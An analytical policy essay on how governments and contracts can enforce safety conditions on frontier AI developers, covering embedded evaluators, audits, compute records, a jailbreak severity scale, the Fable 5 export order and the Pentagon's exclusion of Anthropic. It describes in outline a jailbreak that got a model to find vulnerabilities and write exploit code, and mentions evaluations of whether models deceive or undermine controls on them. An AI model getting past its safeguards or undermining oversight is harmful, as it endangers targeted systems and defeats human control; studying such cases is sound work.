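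An enforcer who read METR's main report would also have had to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have helped other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a fair reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason not to show it to an enforcer in confidence, unless the enforcer is also a competitor. In that case, the evaluator could see everything and tell the enforcer only whether the developer meets each term of the condition.

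OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

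Apollo's assessors at OpenAI have much less access than employees do. They cannot read the company's internal chat and may speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI can withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

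Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI, due to begin in early December, has another gap. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo expects some of the worst risks to arise in internal use. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, while customers and suppliers will get the public version.

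OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these arrangements over time. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher it had recently fired, called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme but thought it broke Altman's pledge, and both judgements seem right. The most useful thing the assessors won is permission to say publicly what they could not see, because an enforcer can then at least tell where their report has gaps.

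### Audits and reports from partners

An auditor compares a company's conduct with a written standard, usually at set intervals. This works well for routine conditions, such as keeping a filter switched on or reporting incidents within three days, but poorly for new dangers that the standard doesn't yet cover. Developers that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and some state laws also require audits.

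An auditor is more likely to catch a violation if it checks more of the records. Suppose a developer switches a filter off on 10 days of the year, and the auditor has to check the records by hand. If it picks 30 days at random, it has about a 58% chance of including at least one of those 10 days. With 90 days, the chance rises to about 94%. Both figures assume that the records are accurate, so the contract should require the logs to be copied automatically to someone other than the developer.

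Partners can notice problems between audits because they use the model all day. Amazon's report on Fable 5 is the best-known example. Security researchers can also report problems, and Anthropic has opened a programme for submitting jailbreaks they find in that model. These reports cost the enforcer almost nothing, but the sender's interests may bias them. A cloud company that sells competing models could exaggerate a flaw, and a company that depends on the developer's goodwill could keep quiet about one. The enforcer should therefore treat a partner's report as a reason to investigate, and have an independent party reproduce the problem before acting on it.

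A developer's employees know more about whether it meets a condition than any partner does. But in the months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Korbak, who had been its technical contact for the outside evaluators investigating the attack. Whatever the reasons for the firings, colleagues may now hesitate to speak to an assessor. A condition that relies on information from staff should forbid the developer from punishing them for providing it.

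### What a cloud company's records show

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government give companies that rent out compute the same kind of duties that banks have. Microsoft had already suggested something like it, but their paper worked out the steps:

1. **Threshold.** The government sets a total amount of computation, at about the level that the leading models of the day needed for training, and revises it as methods improve.
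2. **Identity check.** Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider verifies its registration and directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it. It also asks what the compute is for.
3. **Record.** The provider keeps these details and notes each large supply that it makes or turns down.
4. **Report.** It tells the government about customers who fit a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money is unclear or because they want far more compute than leading models use.
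5. **Denial.** It turns away customers whom the government has barred, and can cut off existing ones at any time.

The ownership test is stricter than Anthropic's 50% rule for its own customers, so the records would show large minority shareholders who fall outside the 50% rule.

A year later Heim and colleagues extended the idea, proposing that providers check American customers as well as foreign ones and verify that customers were doing the work they claimed. Providers already hold most of what they need, since they collect names, payment details and hours of use for billing. Heim and colleagues found that a provider could easily cut off a whole account, but could not cut off one dangerous model without looking at the customer's code or data.

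Only part of this proposal has become law. The 2023 executive order, no longer in force, required US providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad includes ownership checks and denial, but omits the proposal's other purpose, which was to warn the government whenever anyone was about to train an unusually powerful model.

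Even a legal duty may have no effect for years. Egan and Heim recount that American banks mostly ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty and reports rose sharply.

A provider can estimate the size of a training run from its bills. It multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, by the operations each chip can perform in a second, and by the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Suppose a customer rents 40,000 chips for 90 days, which is 86.4 million chip-hours or about 3.1 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 40% of that in practice, then:

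3.1 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so this run would exceed it. But that assumes 40% efficiency. At 30%, the total falls to about 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. A provider near the threshold should therefore report a range, or the rule should count chip-hours and leave out efficiency.

The customer could also rent 20,000 chips from each of two companies, and each company would see a run of about 6 × 10²⁵. Bank customers split cash transactions in the same way once banks had to report those above $10,000. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, though competition law may restrict such sharing. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, would be reporting on itself.

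The estimate also assumes that the customer was training a model, when it may have been serving users or running experiments. Providers can often tell which from power use and network traffic, and a customer that disguises these patterns will probably lose some performance.

These records don't show whether the model is safe. A model with a working filter against weapons questions can use the same number of chip-hours as one without. The filter uses little computing power compared with the model, so switching it off barely changes the bill. Some models that raise concerns about chemical or biological weapons are also too small to reach the threshold. The records are good evidence for conditions about identity or size, such as a promise to notify CAISI before any run above 10²⁶ operations. For other conditions, the enforcer can use them only to decide where to send a tester.

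### Measuring how serious a jailbreak is

When US officials acted on a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in June 2026, they and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate its severity. After the model went back on sale, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with industry partners, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to assign a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

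The table applies the criteria to two invented cases. In the mild case, a phrase widely shared on social media gets a model to point out a well-known flaw in old web-shop software. In the severe case, a text that anyone can copy from a public forum gets the model to write working attacks on many kinds of systems, including hospital and bank systems.

| Criterion | What it measures | Mild case | Severe case |
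|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0, because free scanners find the same flaw | 4, because the attacks are as good as an expert's |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works on | 0, because it works on a single flaw | Top score |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort turns it into a working attack | Low, because the user must write the attack | Top score, because the model does nearly all the work |
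| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of it | Top score | Top score |
| Level | | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The mild case gets CJS-0 despite being public, because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. Without a scale, an enforcer might respond to a viral jailbreak by ordering a frontier model off the market. The score would let it leave the model running and ask for a fix in the next update. In the severe case, it could suspend access the same day, and the developer would have little to dispute. A contract could tie each response to a level, such as a repair within 30 days at CJS-2 and suspension at CJS-4.

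Whoever does the scoring may raise the level set by the total, for example if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it. This guards against a developer that wants to understate a problem.

A developer can still argue about the capability gain, since that depends on what attackers already have. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but finding it today scores zero because every scanner detects it. This is sensible, but it lets a developer answer any report by saying that a rival's model can already do the same. If several developers were equally careless, each could point to the others' models. The enforcer should have an outside evaluator choose the comparison tools. It will also need a different scale for biological weapons, because Anthropic's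 draft covers only hacking.

### False alarms, missed breaches and dependent evaluators

Anthropic set Fable 5's filter to block more borderline requests than its earlier models' filters did, knowing it would also stop some harmless ones. A condition can push a developer to block too much. If the contract only specifies what share of dangerous requests the filter must catch, the easiest way to comply is to block nearly every question about computer security, including those from people defending hospitals. The contract should also limit the share of harmless requests the filter may block.

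The number of blocked requests is also poor evidence of misuse. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 5% of the rest, then out of 100,000 requests it will block 95 dangerous ones and 4,995 harmless ones. An enforcer who treated every block as an attempted attack would be wrong 98% of the time. It is better to use such weak evidence for minor steps, such as asking for logs, and to reserve suspension for breaches that an evaluator has confirmed.

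Evaluators can also miss a breach because they don't want to find one. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no shares in the developer and should not depend on it for money. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Goodfire's position is also awkward because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down.

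Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and the two hope to do a larger assessment in early 2027. An evaluator whose findings embarrass a developer may not be allowed to do another assessment.

An enforcer with strong leverage over the developer can arrange this better than a volunteer can. It can pay the evaluator itself, or split the fee with the developer, and appoint the evaluator for a fixed term that the developer cannot cut short. The contract should list the models, records and staff that the evaluator may see, including models in internal use. Withholding anything on the list should count as a breach and carry the same penalties as the breach it might conceal. Otherwise a developer with something to hide will be better off keeping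 the evaluator out.

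## Stopping a release by export-control order

A government that believes a model on sale is dangerous may not want to wait for a contract's warnings and repair periods. In June 2026, an export-control order from the US Commerce Department, sent as a letter, got Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market within hours. The department wanted more safeguards and withdrew the order 18 days later, after Anthropic had trained a better filter. A customer sued, but the case ended before a judge ruled on whether the order was legal.

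### The voluntary review

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order on reviewing new models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. The head of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to be covered. The government could get access to those models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, whom developers and officials would choose together. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

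The order also states that its framework does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. This does not necessarily contradict the order, because the clause limits only what officials may do under that part of it, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Anthropic could not have sued over the apparent inconsistency, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

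On 12 June the 60 days had barely begun, and officials had no agreed procedure for reviewing a new model or withdrawing one already on sale.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block certain requests, such as requests for hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations that look for software flaws to fix. About 200 firms had access to Mythos, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

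The US government and UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Agencies within the Commerce Department had approved the release a few days earlier, according to people quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. If they are right, voluntary testing gave Anthropic very little protection against the same department.

Amazon's researchers then got past the safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic first, then took its concerns to senior officials on Thursday. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed them with the government on Friday. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico source who said officials had asked Amazon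 for its opinion of the model.

Amazon invests in Anthropic and resells its models, so it would lose money from a report that got Fable 5 withdrawn, though it might benefit as a competitor. It also had reason to be cautious, because its cloud customers might blame it for an attack carried out with a model it sold. These mixed interests make Amazon a more credible source than a company that only competed with Anthropic.

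Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, notes that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody that evening, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and kept its other models running.

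### What Anthropic refused and what it obeyed

According to officials, Anthropic's refusal to act voluntarily led to the order. They told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official called the company's reaction "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

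People close to Anthropic said that it had 90 minutes to comply and that nobody had told it beforehand of a threat to national security. This account and the government's could both be true if officials spent a day asking for a voluntary withdrawal and set the 90-minute deadline only at the end. But Anthropic must have known what the complaint was about, because according to Politico, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the talks that the bypass was narrow and that the model's protections had not broken down. Anthropic's published timeline doesn't mention a request for a voluntary withdrawal, so the evidence that it refused one comes from the government's side.

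Once the request became a legal order, Anthropic obeyed it but objected publicly, writing that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release a new model. A few days earlier, however, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found it unacceptably dangerous. He wanted that power to come with protection against arbitrary or political decisions, which the government's letter did not offer because it gave no reasons.

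Some people suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon. The order did not apply to OpenAI's models, even though they had shown comparable abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The administration denied any connection, and an official told the *Financial Times* that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute. Hegseth's remark is weak evidence of why Commerce issued the order, because he runs a different department. Commerce withdrew the order after a technical fix, which supports the official explanation but does not explain why only one company got a letter.

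### How the letter worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls on goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Most of its rules are public and apply to everyone. An "is informed" letter applies to one company, and BIS can use it as follows:

1. BIS decides that something the company has is subject to the export rules. In this case it was the two models.
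2. It writes to the company that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS does not have to publish it or invite comments.
3. The company applies for a licence. Anthropic had to do so through a government website and mention the letter in its application, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).
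4. If the company exports without a licence, it risks criminal and civil penalties.
5. The requirement lasts until BIS sends another letter that changes or withdraws it.

BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this power familiar but the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because the order covered every foreign national in the world.

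The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic would need a licence to let a Canadian programmer use Fable 5 whether she worked in Toronto or in Seattle on a temporary visa. It would not need one if she worked in Seattle as a permanent resident. Anthropic therefore needed to know users' immigration status as well as their location.

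Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick did not say which intelligence use he had in mind, or why a risk concerning a few countries justified a ban on Canadians. The worldwide scope makes more sense if officials feared that hostile users would disguise their location. Anthropic already blocked access from China, so an order limited to China would have changed little.

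An export order is also an odd way to deal with a safety flaw, because it bars only foreigners from access. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American criminals could have kept using the jailbreak while friendly foreign governments lost access to the model. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality and citizenship, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). In a similar case, the company might be able to keep serving Americans, which would help its business but make the order less useful against a dangerous model.

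### Is using a model an export?

The lawfulness of the order depends largely on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner asks its model a question and gets an answer. The model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. The user never receives its weights, the numbers learned in training that someone would need to run a copy.

BIS had previously said, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. These opinions were still on its website in June, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In a 2016 rule, BIS also explained that potential access alone does not count as a release of a technology, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

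Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power.

Commerce's best argument would be that access to a model gives away the technology, because a developer can copy some of the model's abilities by asking it a great many questions and training another model on the answers. This method is known as distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies use it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that engineers can often work out an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as a deemed export.

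Rozenshtein, a law professor, offers the government a better argument. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable 5 explained to a foreigner how to build one, its answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. When the safeguards are unreliable, nobody can predict which answers will be dangerous, so officials could justify blocking all of them. However, Lutnick's letter covered the models and did not mention particular answers or tools. The argument also works only if the safeguards are bad enough to justify a total ban, which the two sides disputed.

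The government's legal case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked with the weights, because the weights are clearly technology. But restricting those employees could have denied model access to some of the researchers who might repair the safeguards. Commerce would probably have struggled to defend the order in court as it applied to ordinary customers. When Commerce restricted remote use of advanced chips in November 2026, it put conditions on exporting the chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That approach avoids the question of whether remote use is itself an export.

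Sanctions law might not have been an easier legal basis. The Treasury can use its sanctions powers to restrict cloud services, as it has done for Russia, but the statute behind those powers protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

### The customer that sued

Anthropic did not go to court, but Legion, a US-based company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Legion employs software developers in Canada and had been using Fable 5 to build its product. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because it could not recover the ground it was losing to competitors, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also worried that the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

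Legion argued that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised, including under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to stop the government from enforcing it during the case (The Next Web, 2026). A week later Commerce withdrew the order, and Legion dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026).

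The suit therefore produced no ruling on the arguments about access and exports. It may have given Commerce a reason to settle quickly, but the effect was probably small because talks with Anthropic were already well advanced. The next developer to receive such a letter will have the same legal arguments and no precedent to rely on. The government will also lack a precedent, but this matters less to it because the developer has to comply while the case goes on.

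Lawmakers had also started asking questions about the order. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), dated 18 June and issued by Rep. Liccardo's office, they wrote that it seemed to be a significant new use of export powers and could matter for the whole American AI industry.

### How serious the bypass was

Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which people who defend computer systems do every day.

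In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities when given the tasks from Amazon's report. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the one demonstration of an attack could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. On this evidence, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing that other models did not already offer. Anthropic later made this consideration part of its draft scale for rating jailbreaks.

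These are a company's tests of its own product, and outsiders would need Amazon's report to repeat them. They also cover only what Amazon's researchers asked for. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, the safeguards are the main thing that stops the public from using one of the best hacking systems in the world. An official who learned that somebody had got past them on the third day could reasonably wonder what a determined attacker would get in a month. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

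Independent opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher and former OpenAI board member, said nobody can fully fix jailbreaks and the government should expect similar things from OpenAI's and Google's models. If one narrow jailbreak is sufficient grounds for withdrawing a model, officials could withdraw almost any model they liked.

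Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier against the technique. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8 instead. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and a different technique might get past the classifier much more often.

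According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the same safeguards that had led another part of their department to issue an emergency order. CAISI no longer publishes its findings, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word for this. If an enforcer wants people to believe its decision was technical, it should let its testers publish at least a summary of their opinion.

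### How allied governments reacted

The European Commission lost access to Anthropic's latest models soon after gaining it. The Commission said the models were useful for defence against hackers but raised serious security concerns, and that it was assessing what the order meant for Europeans. It also warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". This was a mild response, perhaps because the Commission shared some of the American worries and expected the dispute to end soon.

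Allies had more reason to complain about who got the models back first. The partial clearance of 26 June went to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. Toner called export controls "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose, because allies were supposed to be using the model to strengthen their defences then. A hospital network in Germany has the same software flaws as one in Ohio, and hackers may well attack whichever network has not been able to look for them.

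Commerce was already approving organisations one at a time, so it could have reduced this harm by including vetted defenders in allied countries in the first clearance.

### What Anthropic did to get the models back

In his first letter, Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not what would persuade Commerce to lift the requirement, so Anthropic had to find that out in talks. It held virtual meetings with officials over the weekend, and its technical staff went to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick. Amodei stayed out of the negotiations over the two models, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz.

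On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made significant progress. He let organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Starting with Mythos 5 made sense despite its weaker safeguards, because Commerce could check a short list of users. In a third letter, on 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

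Besides the new classifier, Anthropic announced four commitments to the government, all of which mean more safeguards or more scrutiny:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and its own staff will help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let officials test the repairs, and show them its reports on hackers before publication.
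- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

It is unclear which of these the government demanded. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases", but he gave no details. Anthropic describes its list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. None of the commitments has a date or a quantity, so Anthropic could do a lot or almost nothing to meet them, and officials would have difficulty showing a breach. The government's main recourse is another letter from Lutnick.

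A published rule would be fairer to developers and probably more effective. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS knows which technical features worry it, it could list them in a temporary category that the export rules already provide for new technologies. Developers could then test for those features before launch. An "is informed" letter would remain useful in an emergency, but it should come with a reason, criteria for lifting it and a deadline for officials to review it.

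### What cooperating cost OpenAI

OpenAI was about to release a new model, GPT-5.6, while Anthropic was negotiating. The administration again asked for more caution, this time in the form of a limited launch, and OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it announced a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It released the model publicly on 9 July.

| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
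|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | On sale to the public | Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | Off for all customers | Approved US organisations | Approved partners |
| 1 to 8 July | On sale to the public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Approved partners |
| From 9 July | On sale to the public | As before | On sale to the public |

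Fable 5 was unavailable for about 19 days, while GPT-5.6 was limited to a restricted group for 13, so by that measure cooperation was about six days faster. It was also less disruptive, because Anthropic had to withdraw a model people were already using, while no customer had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. HSF Kramer concludes that working with officials may be faster than suing them.

The six days are weak evidence of what Anthropic lost by refusing, because it would have needed a new classifier even if it had withdrawn Fable 5 when officials first asked. If the classifier took ten days and CAISI needed two more to test it, a voluntary withdrawal would have lasted 12 days, and refusing added seven. If the work needed the full 19 days, refusing added none. Neither company has published enough about its schedule to settle this, and OpenAI might have begun with a short preview even without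 the government's request.

A clearer effect of refusing was that Anthropic lost control over what it had to switch off. Officials say they had asked it to switch off only Fable 5. The order also took Mythos 5 away from organisations using it for defence, for two weeks or more, and barred Anthropic's foreign staff from both models.

The companies were also in different positions. Anthropic was in a lawsuit with the Pentagon, and somebody had found a flaw in its product after launch. OpenAI had no such dispute and could negotiate before anyone depended on the model. It had also just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its cooperation was partly a result of the order. Two cases are too few to separate these influences. OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and told the government that such reviews were not sustainable. A two-week delay may be tolerable once but burdensome if it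 happens with every release.

A developer that gets a request like the one in June has options between withdrawing its model and leaving it unchanged. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have offered to spend a week also sending Opus 4.8 all requests to search code for security flaws, while CAISI tried to reproduce Amazon's result. Customers would have lost one function and kept the rest. Officials might have rejected the offer, but they would have had to explain why the whole model needed to be withdrawn.

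## Excluding a developer from government contracts

The Pentagon required Anthropic to drop safety limits so that it could use Claude for "all lawful purposes". In February 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the government excluded it from much more than the contract in dispute. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in California and losing in Washington, D.C. Both rulings still stood in late November.

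### The two limits and the deadline

The military had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's rules for it were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive hacking, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The rules banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and launches the strike itself. These two bans were written rules with no technical enforcement. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not alter a model or switch it off after delivering it.

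In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which covered lethal decisions and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy phone-location records and have Claude combine them with social-media posts to follow thousands of people at once, and the term "all lawful purposes" would probably allow this.

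The Pentagon denied wanting to use Claude in either way, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. It objected to letting a supplier decide. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic might have led other suppliers to ask for their own.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5pm on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats contradicted each other, because the designation treated Anthropic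 as a danger to national security and the Act would have treated it as essential. The judge in California later cited this as evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic would sabotage anything.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government then excluded Anthropic but did not compel it to comply. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, to stop supplying Anthropic with compute.

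Several agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, began ending their use of Claude within days. The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." An enforcer may well keep negotiating after imposing a penalty to change the other party's position, but Congress did not create the designation as a bargaining tool. An official who uses it must find that national security requires the exclusion, and Michael's email made that finding hard to believe.

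### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices, each under a different law. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier of information technology, but Congress defined the risk more broadly in the later law.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 defence law | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
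| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Findings the official must make in writing | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and milder measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, and which kinds of exclusion the agency may use |
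| Other checks | The secretary must tell Congress which milder measures he considered. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | |
| Notice to the supplier | The law does not require it in advance, though the Constitution may | Notice and a chance to respond come first, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Reach to contractors | Technology they supply for national-security systems | Subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
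| Court review | An ordinary federal court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days |

Neither law lets the Pentagon control a contractor's other business. An aircraft maker may have to keep Claude out of a targeting system, but it can still use Claude to answer questions from airlines. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic, but he never withdrew the ban. Law firms had already warned defence contractors to reconsider their dealings with the company.

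### Why the California court ruled for Anthropic

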